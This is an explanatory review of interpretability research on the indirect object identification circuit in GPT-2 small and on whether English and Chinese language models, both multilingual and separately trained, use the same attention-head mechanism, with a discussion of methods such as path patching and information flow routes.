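# Shared circuits for indirect object identification in English and Chinese language models

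## The circuit found in GPT-2 and the question about other languages

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a small language task that researchers use to study the internal workings of language models. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A model must choose between the two names, and the clue is that "John" has already appeared twice. In 2022 a group from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley traced how one English model, GPT-2 small, makes this choice. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same mechanism handles the task in Chinese. They reported that a single multilingual model uses the same mechanism for both languages, and that two models trained separately on English and Chinese develop much the same mechanism. They also found components that are active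 when a model forms the English past tense but not in the matching Chinese task.

Both studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations that its parts carry out.

### The parts of a transformer

All the models in these studies are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every later component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

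Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network (FFN, also known as an MLP). Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query at the position it writes to and a key at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The head then sums the value from each position, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the stream. The FFN transforms the information at each position separately.

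GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers write "9.6" for head 6 of layer 9, numbering both from zero. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a given task.

### The circuit, position by position

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built their IOI prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object. On average, the indirect object received 49% of the probability across all tokens the model could produce.

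In the prompt, IO labels "Mary", S1 the first "John", S2 the second "John", and END the final "to", where the model must answer. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discounting the one that repeats, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this.

In the earliest step, previous-token heads copy information about S1, "John", into the residual stream at the next token, "went".

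Two groups of heads detect the repetition at S2. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from S2 to "went", which they can locate because the previous-token heads have marked it as following a "John". Interpretability researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences (having seen A B, they predict B after the next A). In this circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to S1.

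The remaining steps happen at END. S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and move information about the repeated name to END, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. When the S-inhibition heads are working, the name-mover heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' output, this attention shifted back towards S1.

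| Class of head | Acts at | Looks at | Heads in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | token after S1 | S1 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token | S2 | S1 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Induction | S2 | token after S1 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | END | S2 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name-mover | END | IO | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name-mover | END | the names | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name-mover | END | varies by head | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

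Wang and colleagues tested directly whether name movers copy names. They took the residual stream at a name, computed what a head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the top five logits. It was in more than 95% of samples for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The last two rows of the table list heads that are not part of the recipe. Negative name-mover heads lower the score of the names they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging helps the model avoid high losses in training when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. It is unclear why a model would have these backups, but the proposed explanation is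 dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Wang and colleagues separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, a token signal ("avoid John") and a position signal ("avoid the place where S1 stands"). They fed the heads' outputs from altered prompts into the original run, so that either signal could be intact, scrambled or reversed. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact. Reversing only the token signal lowered it to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so that the model favoured "John". The position signal clearly matters more, and it seems to encode relative position, because a longer opening before the names made almost no difference when the distance from S1 to S2 stayed the same.

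If this account is right and the model relies on repetition, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of a prompt made GPT-2 small rank the subject first 23% of the time. With a control sentence that repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

### How good the explanation is

Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The average preserves the information that a name appears in a certain position, but removes which name it is and that one name repeats. Setting the outputs to zero is cruder, since later parts of the model may depend on their usual values.

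They then set three criteria. Write F for the mean logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit.

- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness** asks whether circuit and model still agree after the same damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. A search for the worst case, however, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.
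- **Minimality** asks whether every head earns its place. For each one there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well makes a clear difference. All of them passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The completeness result is worrying because 3.09 is nearly the size of the whole effect. The faithfulness result is also less reassuring when compared with that of a smaller version of the circuit, which has no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. The smaller version's gap was just 0.1, less than the full circuit's, even though it leaves out parts the model uses. So the broad route from S2 to END to the output has good support, but the list of 26 heads is probably incomplete.

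### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found most of the circuit by working backwards from the output using path patching, a method they introduced. It measures how much one component, the sender, affects another, the receiver, excluding effects that pass through the heads in between. The method needs an original prompt and a contrasting one, which here is the version with three unrelated names.

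1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every component outputs.
2. Hold all heads at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the contrasting prompt.
3. Run the original prompt under these conditions, letting the FFNs recompute.
4. Record what the receiver would now take in.
5. Run the original prompt once more, with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value, and compare the logit difference with the normal one.

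A large fall means that the link carries information the task needs. With the logits as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large falls, which is how the researchers found the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused rises. The researchers then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found the S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process from there.

This is causal evidence, because the experimenter changes something and the answer changes. But it covers only what differs between the two prompts, so anything both require, such as recognising that a name should come next, cancels out. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, argue that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. They also point out that effects measured one link at a time may mispredict what happens when many links fail together, as the backup name movers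 illustrate. The GPT-2 study has a further gap because it traced only attention heads. Disabling any single FFN after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

### Information flow routes

Path patching also becomes slow in large models, and for some tasks no suitable contrasting prompt exists. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, proposed a method that needs neither a contrast nor repeated runs. It uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Suppose that at some point the stream y is the sum of vectors z₁ to zₘ, each from a different source. The importance of one of them is its share of the total closeness to y:

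$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, if y = (4, 2) is the sum of (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so the importances are about 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The method starts at the top of the stream at the last position, keeps every contribution whose importance is above a chosen threshold, moves to the positions those contributions came from, and repeats. Running it on many prompts gives each head an activation frequency, the share of prompts on which the method keeps that head's contribution.

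Ferrando and Voita recovered the heads of the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, along with several others that were active on nearly every prompt. Subtracting the frequencies for three-name prompts removed those extra heads, as well as the previous-token heads, which mattered equally for both kinds of prompt. The analysis took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated form of patching.

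Information flow routes are computed without intervening on the model, so they can misjudge how much a head matters. A head can write a large vector that later components don't use. The opposite error is also possible. In the toy example, the third vector scores zero because it points away from the sum, though removing it would change the result. Mueller and colleagues measured how closely the circuits found by each method match the full model's behaviour, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For IOI in GPT-2 small, information flow routes scored 0.42, random circuits 0.75, and exact patching of individual links 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, a small multilingual model, the routes scored 0.69, barely better than random at 0.72, and in two larger models they did worse than random. Patching also did worse on Qwen-2.5 than on GPT-2 small, scoring 0.49. A similar activation frequency in two languages is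 therefore a reason to examine a head more closely, but it doesn't prove that the head does the same thing in both.

### Why the answer for Chinese was open

Zhang and colleagues used both methods to test whether a model uses shared circuitry when English and Chinese use the same grammatical process, and whether it uses different circuitry when the languages need different processes.

Earlier work gave reasons to expect sharing between languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, studied a model trained on text in 104 languages. After they fine-tuned it to label parts of speech in Urdu, it labelled Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. Accuracy was only 49% from English to Japanese, and transfer generally worked best between languages with the same word order. English and Chinese both normally put the verb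 between subject and object, so they are a relatively favourable pair.

Other results suggested that models use separate components for different languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons, the individual units inside FFNs, that fire mainly for one or two languages. Switching off the Chinese-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B lowered the rated quality of its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, found subnetworks that depend more heavily than the full model on training data from their own language.

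These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mostly in the lowest and highest layers, so the middle layers could still process different languages in the same way. They also examined FFNs, whereas the IOI circuit consists of attention heads. Ferrando and Voita had found attention heads in Llama 2 that specialise in non-English text, but none that specialise in a single language.

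Models reuse parts freely, so even a large overlap between the English and Chinese circuits would mean little until we know how much two different tasks in the same language share. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects in a list. The tasks look unrelated, yet 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%, were the same.

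*The Same but Different* first appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and then at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The preprint already limited its results to specific tasks and datasets. In the conference version, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) called the work a "focused case study" and said it covered one language pair and a few phenomena. They also added an IOI circuit for a second multilingual model, Qwen2, but did not change the main claims in the abstract.

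## English and Chinese in one multilingual model

Zhang and colleagues looked for a shared circuit inside a single network, BLOOM-560M, a small model from an open multilingual family. As in the GPT-2 study, they built their prompts from fifteen templates. ChatGPT translated the templates and names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the results. Each name is a single token, so the model can give its whole answer in one prediction.

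The Chinese prompts also name two people and repeat one of the names, but they aren't word-for-word translations of the English prompts. One of them, 当玛丽和约翰去商店，约翰把小吃给了, literally reads "when Mary and John go store, John *ba* snack gave". The particle *ba* (把) lets the object, "snack", come before the verb. The model therefore has to predict the recipient's name right after "gave" in Chinese, but after "to" in English.

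BLOOM handles the task well in both languages. It scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese prompts (its accuracy). The right name was its top prediction out of the whole vocabulary on 96% of English prompts and 93% of Chinese prompts (its zero-rank rate). Zhang and colleagues also list scores for "flipped" prompts, presumably with the names' roles swapped. On these, Chinese accuracy rose to 100% and the Chinese zero-rank rate to 99.5%, while the English zero-rank rate fell to 91%. The arrangement of the names therefore affects performance about as much as the language does.

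### How often each head is active

For their first comparison, Zhang and colleagues used information flow routes on 50 prompts per language. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its importance was above 0.03, or 3% of the total, the threshold that Ferrando and Voita had used.

Activation frequency measures how often a head's importance passes the threshold, but not how large that importance is. Suppose a head has importances of 0.05, 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.06 on five English prompts. It passes the threshold on three of them, so its activation frequency is 0.6. If its importances on five Chinese prompts are 0.031, 0.035, 0.032, 0.01 and 0.02, its activation frequency is again 0.6, even though its average importance is almost 30% smaller.

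Each head then has one frequency for English and one for Chinese, and a correlation measures how closely these frequencies rise and fall together across heads (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 is none). The correlation between English IOI and Chinese IOI was 0.72. As a control, Zhang and colleagues compared English IOI with a task in which BLOOM puts English verbs into the past tense, and got 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that the English IOI frequencies account for about 52% of the variation in the Chinese IOI frequencies and about 23% of the variation in the past-tense frequencies.

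Switching language changed the pattern of head use less than switching task did. This fits the idea of a shared circuit, but the study has only one control task. Its past-tense prompts differ from the IOI prompts in sentence structure, vocabulary and type of answer, so it is unclear which difference lowered the correlation. The study also doesn't report how strongly two separate batches of English IOI prompts correlate. If that figure were 0.95, the 0.72 between English and Chinese would indicate a substantial difference between the languages; if it were 0.75, there would be almost none. A Chinese control task would help show whether Chinese IOI looks more like English IOI or more like other Chinese tasks.

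Some of the 0.72 probably has little to do with IOI. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many heads active in both English IOI and the control were also active in Chinese IOI, and suggested that these are generic heads that would be active in a wide range of tasks. They left a quantitative test of this to future work.

### The circuit by type of head

Zhang and colleagues applied path patching in each language to find out what the heads do, then checked those heads against the definitions from the GPT-2 study. They later repeated the procedure on Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, which focuses strongly on English and Chinese. The table shows the number of heads named in their circuit diagrams and the layers that each class spans. It combines the two languages, so some heads belong to only one language's circuit.

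| Class of head | Heads in BLOOM-560M (layers) | Heads in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 5 (4–7) | 6 (1–13) |
| Duplicate-token | 3 (0–11) | 11, plus others not named (1–13) |
| Induction | 10 (6–10) | 7 (9–16) |
| S-inhibition | 6 (12–22) | 8 (13–22) |
| Name-mover | 11 (18–21) | 6 (16–21) |
| Negative name-mover | 3 (17–21) | 3 (20–23) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the English and Chinese circuits in BLOOM as "highly similar", and most of the same heads perform the same functions in both. The heads fall into the same classes as those in GPT-2 small, apart from the backup name movers. They also appear in roughly the order the GPT-2 account predicts, with the heads that detect repetition mostly in the first half of the network and the name movers near the end.

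To check the early classes of heads, the researchers fed the model sequences of random tokens. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads attended where their definitions predict, on both English and Chinese tokens. This is good evidence that they have the same function in both languages. Random tokens have no grammar, so a head that passes the test is matching or locating tokens, which doesn't require information about subjects or indirect objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model handles "the same syntactic process" with one circuit. Their evidence fits a more modest reading equally well, in which the model uses one general procedure in both languages to find a repeated word and copy the other one.

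A few heads don't fit this pattern. S-inhibition heads can only influence name movers in later layers, but two of BLOOM's, 21.2 and 22.3, come too late to influence any name mover in the diagram, so their role is unclear. In Qwen2, four heads (9.6, 11.10, 11.11 and 11.13) appear as both duplicate-token and induction heads, so the classes are less distinct there.

The Qwen2 result makes it less likely that the sharing is specific to BLOOM, but it is weaker evidence than the BLOOM result because Zhang and colleagues report neither Qwen2's accuracy on IOI nor a correlation between its English and Chinese head frequencies.

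### What overlap can show

Merullo and colleagues attribute the 78% overlap between the circuits for IOI and their colour-naming task to a shared procedure. In the colour task, GPT-2 medium reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to name the colour of one object. Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and copy one item from several candidates. The circuits differ mainly in how they use the repetition, which marks a name to avoid in IOI and the object whose colour to copy in the colour task.

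This 78% and the correlation of 0.72 measure different things and come from different models, so together they do not show that two English tasks can share as much as two languages do. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to select the top 2% of heads at each stage for each task, then counted how many of the selected heads appeared in both circuits. A different cutoff would give a different percentage. The correlation instead uses graded frequencies from information flow routes, with no selection step, and heads that are inactive in both tasks can raise it.

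Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues also studied a task in which GPT-2 medium completes a year so that it falls after an earlier one, and only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit (about 17%) were also in the IOI circuit. The circuit for recalling capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with the IOI circuit, all of them heads that copy the answer to the output. Overlap therefore seems to depend more on the operations that tasks share, such as copying, than on their grammar. Overlap can also vary with model size. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output, IOI and the colour task shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the XL heads still copied words in both tasks. Larger multilingual models might likewise use different heads for English and Chinese while following the same procedure.

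Two studies tested whether circuits that look alike also work alike. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, took 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as IOI with two people and with three, and tried each variant's circuit on the other. Both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median overlap in connections was 0.54 where both carried over and 0.45 where neither did, so overlap was a poor guide to which circuits were interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that different circuits did the same job in a word-copying task. Repeated searches on the same kind of input produced circuits that shared between about 39% and 80% of their connections, depending on the model. Both studies compared connections, which are more fine-grained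 than the heads that Zhang and colleagues compared. Still, their results suggest that the best way to find out whether two circuits are the same is to test each in place of the other.

Merullo and colleagues did a similar experiment with GPT-2 medium, which got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, partly because its three S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers made these heads and a negative name mover behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the name movers responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap between the circuits.

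### Moving activations between languages

Zhang and colleagues did not run a comparable test between English and Chinese. They report no faithfulness score for either circuit in BLOOM, so it is unknown how much of the model's preference for the right name the listed heads alone can reproduce. They also did not move activations from a prompt in one language to a prompt in the other.

The workshop paper *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes three conditions that a claim about a shared mechanism should meet. They would apply to IOI as follows.

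- **Necessity:** disabling the circuit lowers the model's preference for the right name by at least a set amount, in both languages.
- **Sufficiency:** activations copied from a prompt with a different answer push the output towards that answer. For example, take an English prompt that repeats "John", so that the answer is "Mary". Activations from a Chinese prompt that repeats 玛丽 (Mary) should push the model towards "John".
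- **Invariance:** these effects hold across languages. Copying activations from a prompt with the same meaning in the other language should change very little, and so should swapping only the features that mark which language the text is in.

The test consists of many such interventions. For each language *e*, let T(*e*) be the share of interventions in that language that turn out as predicted. The circuit passes only if even the worst language reaches a minimum η:

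$$\min_e T(e) \geq \eta$$

Long sets η so that few placebo circuits, such as random ones, pass the same test. Each language can have its own circuit with some language-specific parts, so the heads need not be identical, and a learned map can translate activations from one language's circuit to the other's. This is sensible because the same information may take a different form in Chinese, but a flexible map could itself perform computation that is then credited to the model. Long therefore fits the map on separate data and limits how far it can distort the activations.

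By this standard, the BLOOM result is incomplete. Path patching shows that individual heads matter in each language, which partly supports necessity, but there is no test of the whole circuit and no evidence of sufficiency across languages. In GPT-2, the S-inhibition heads sent both a position signal and a token signal. If BLOOM's heads do the same, the position signal might transfer directly, since the position of the repeated name could mean the same thing in both languages, but a token signal for avoiding "John" might not work for 约翰.

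Long's rule is still a proposal. The paper sets out experiments on gender in translation between European languages and doesn't apply the rule to IOI or Chinese. Some evidence from other tasks suggests that mechanisms can transfer between languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) isolated mechanisms in one language and tried them in another. They found consistent transfer in four models and three grammatical constructions, including subject-verb agreement.

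### Same heads, different signals

The most direct follow-up on IOI looks at what the heads send one another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++, a method that traces the circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model. It starts from the score that determines how much a head at position *d* attends to position *s*. If x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, the score breaks up into a sum over pairs of directions:

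$$\text{score}(d,s) = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

The directions u_k and v_k and the strengths σ_k come from the head's weights. A pair raises the score a lot when x_d points strongly along u_k and x_s along v_k. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the head's attention and removes them, strongest first, until the attention drops below a threshold. The removed signals become links in the circuit, and the method then repeats the search on the heads that wrote them.

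Before turning to other languages, Franco and colleagues found that circuits vary considerably within English. The indirect object can be the first of the two opening names, as in the Mary and John example, or the second. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups by this order, while those of Pythia-160M, another English model, grouped by the wording of the sentence. In GPT-2, name mover 9.9 was part of the circuit for both name orders but received very different signals in each. When the indirect object came second, four heads marked it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues regard these automated labels as suggestive, but the signals themselves differ, so one head can do the same job with different inputs even within one language.

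The multilingual experiment used 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four sentence templates, both name orders, and names that are natural in each language. The prompts were traced in two models, mGPT and Gemma-2 2B. Mostly the same heads and FFNs were active in all four languages, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for English and Chinese.

The signals were less uniform. Franco and colleagues treated each circuit as a set of links, each with a specific direction, and defined the distance between two circuits as the fraction of their combined links that they do not share. Circuits with links {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} share two of four links, so the distance between them is 0.5. Two circuits with the same heads can still be far apart if the links between those heads have different directions.

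In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. Some signals are therefore common to all four languages, while others are specific to one or a few. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the rest. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped only by language.

The distances also tended to be smaller between more closely related languages. In mGPT they correlated at 0.83 with differences in syntax and at 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. For Gemma-2 2B the figures were 0.80 and 0.84. Four languages give only six pairs, however, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. Three pairs compare English with a Romance language and three compare two Romance languages, so a split between English and the rest could produce much of the trend. Some of the language-specific signals may also reflect the word just before the answer, which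 is "to" in English, "para" in Portuguese and "à" in French.

Different signals don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether one group's circuit would work on another group's prompts.

They did not test Chinese, which is more distant from English than the Romance languages are. If the trend holds, English and Chinese circuits in one model would share most of their heads but fewer of their signals. The BLOOM comparison could not have detected this because it measured which heads take part and what kind of function they perform, without separating the signals that pass between them.

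## English and Chinese models trained separately

BLOOM and Qwen2 each learned English and Chinese with a single set of weights. Some of the sharing inside them could therefore arise because using the same heads for both languages saves limited capacity. That would not explain similarities between two models trained separately, so Zhang and colleagues also compared an English-only model with a Chinese-only one.

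Earlier work had already shown that separately trained models represent text in similar ways. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained small BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, with one language per model. They then looked for a simple way to turn one model's vectors into another's. Let X hold the first model's vectors for some words or sentences, and Y the second model's vectors for their translations. The best mapping is

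$$W^* = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F$$

The bars measure the total mismatch. The condition under "arg min" lets W rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them, so W works well only if the two sets of vectors already have much the same shape. Such a mapping worked for single words, words in context and whole sentences. With this kind of mapping, a parser trained on the English model's vectors could also parse Chinese sentences encoded by the Chinese model. The match was closer for related languages.

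Two models can compute similar vectors for the same sentence using different circuits. Nobody had compared the circuits for IOI.

### GPT-2 small and CPM

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 small for English. For Chinese, they used a distilled version of CPM-Generate, a smaller model trained to imitate the original. According to the paper, the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters.

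The Chinese model, CPM, is clearly worse at the task than GPT-2. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5%. The right name was GPT-2's top prediction on 97.5% of prompts and CPM's on only 57.5%. On the other 27% of prompts where CPM ranked the right name above the wrong one, it ranked some other token above both. The gap in top predictions was smaller on the "flipped" prompts, where the right name came first 95.5% of the time for GPT-2 and 73% for CPM.

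The table below lists the heads that path patching identified in each model. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads are taken from Wang and colleagues, because the diagram by Zhang and colleagues lists the same four heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) as both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. The repetition is almost certainly a copying error, and it doesn't affect the Chinese half of the comparison.

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | CPM (Chinese) |
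|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.0 |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none found |
| Copy-suppression | none listed | 11.2 |

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from disabling head 7.0 in CPM. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the indirect object. The GPT-2 account predicts this result, because S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. CPM appears to use one head for this job, while GPT-2 uses four. The researchers don't report how far the model's accuracy fell.

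The two circuits match less closely in other respects. Heads 8.9 and 9.10 copy the indirect object, but 11.7 copies both names, so it can't do much to help CPM choose between them. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found two heads that behave this way (10.2 and 11.9) and classed them as backup name movers. The diagram also shows no previous-token heads for either model, although GPT-2's induction heads depend on them. As with BLOOM, there is no faithfulness score for the Chinese circuit, and one would matter more here because CPM fails so often.

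### What "the same circuit" means across models

In BLOOM, head 18.7 is the same set of weights whichever language it processes, but heads with the same number in GPT-2 and CPM have no such connection, because the two models were trained separately. The outputs of all the heads in a layer are added together, so two heads within a layer could swap positions along with their weights without changing what the model does. Which head ends up with which job depends on the random starting weights and the course of training. The table contains one match by number, head 5.5, which is an induction head in both models by coincidence. Head 11.2 lowers the score of the repeated name in CPM, while in GPT-2 it is a backup name mover that mostly raises it.

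The claim that both models "adopt nearly the same circuit" must therefore mean that they contain heads with the same roles, connected in the same order. Zhang and colleagues note that the patching heatmaps, which show how much each head matters, look "quite different" for the two models, and they attribute this to the different training data. This difference is compatible with the claim about roles, and would count against it only if the positions of heads were comparable between the models.

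The order of the roles adds little evidence, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written, so any model with these roles must have them in this order. The presence of the roles in both models still needs explaining. The method may partly have favoured this result. Path patching identifies important heads without assuming what they do, but Zhang and colleagues then classified them using tests that Wang and colleagues had designed for GPT-2. A head with a different function could therefore have been misclassified as the most similar known type.

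### Negative heads and copy suppression

Zhang and colleagues report only one difference, at the end of the circuit. GPT-2 has negative name movers, while CPM has a "copy suppression" head, a type they credit to earlier work on Pythia, another English model. But *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), the work they cite, is mainly about GPT-2 small, and the head it explains, 10.7, is one of the two negative name movers.

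McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression in three steps. After "All's fair in love and", GPT-2's earlier layers predict "love" again, because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the first "love". It then lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained. The other negative name mover, 11.10, also performs copy suppression. The researchers found only weaker examples in Pythia.

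This explains why the negative heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer in IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, so head 10.7 suppresses it, though not by enough to change the model's answer. It also partly explains why GPT-2 recovers some of its performance when researchers disable the name movers. The negative heads then have less of a prediction to suppress, so they reduce the preference for the right answer by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to this.

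"Negative name mover" and "copy suppression" are therefore two names for the same heads in GPT-2, so the contrast in the diagram is partly a difference in labels. But the heads in the two models also behave differently. GPT-2's head 10.7 lowers the score of the name that the model is about to predict, which is normally the right one, while CPM's head 11.2 lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11.2 reads directly from the duplicate-token heads, whereas copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it responds to a prediction. One experiment could settle whether 11.2 performs copy suppression. If it does, its attention to the repeated name should drop when earlier layers stop predicting that name, even though the name still appears twice.

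Evidence from a larger English model suggests that the difference is not due to language. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative head, 19.1, that attends only to S2 and lowers the score of the repeated name, much as 11.2 does in CPM. In their path patching, it had the largest effect on the logit difference of any head. McDougall and colleagues tested the same model for copy suppression, and the two heads that stood out were among the three with the strongest effect against the right answer in IOI. GPT-2 Medium therefore seems to contain negative heads of both kinds. Two sizes of one English model differ in the same way as GPT-2 small and CPM, so ordinary variation between models is enough to explain the contrast.

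McDougall and colleagues offer three tentative theories of why negative heads form, and none depends on English. The heads may keep the model from becoming overconfident, correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or offset a side effect of using the same matrix to read input tokens and score output tokens. Removing head 10.7's direct effect on the output turned GPT-2 from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which gives the first theory some support. The third theory can't fully explain negative heads, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still has weak copy suppression.

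### Why separate models might converge

Zhang and colleagues ask which regularities shared by English and Chinese could produce such specific components in both models. Grammar is one candidate, since the prompts in both languages introduce two people and then make one of them the giver. A model that tracks who gives and who receives would need similar mechanisms for each language.

A less linguistic explanation is that words, including names, recur in long texts in every language, so a model predicts better if it can detect repeats and copy from earlier in the passage. Training on such text could produce the general find-and-copy procedure that also fits the BLOOM results. CPM's induction and duplicate-token heads likewise work on random tokens.

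The transformer architecture could also explain why the circuits are similar. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any transformer that solves IOI by noticing the repeated name must use them to compare the two mentions of "John" and carry the result to END. BLOOM and Qwen2 are deeper than GPT-2 and have heads with the same roles, so the exact size of the model can't be decisive. But they are also transformers, so they don't show whether a different architecture would produce a similar circuit.

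With one model per language, the study can't separate these three explanations, since each predicts the similarities between GPT-2 and CPM. All three could be partly right. The differences between the models could come from language, training data, distillation or the random starting weights. A better design would train several models per language from different starting weights, to see whether an English and a Chinese model differ more than two English models do. Training models on artificial sequences with repetition but no grammar would show whether the roles can emerge without grammar.

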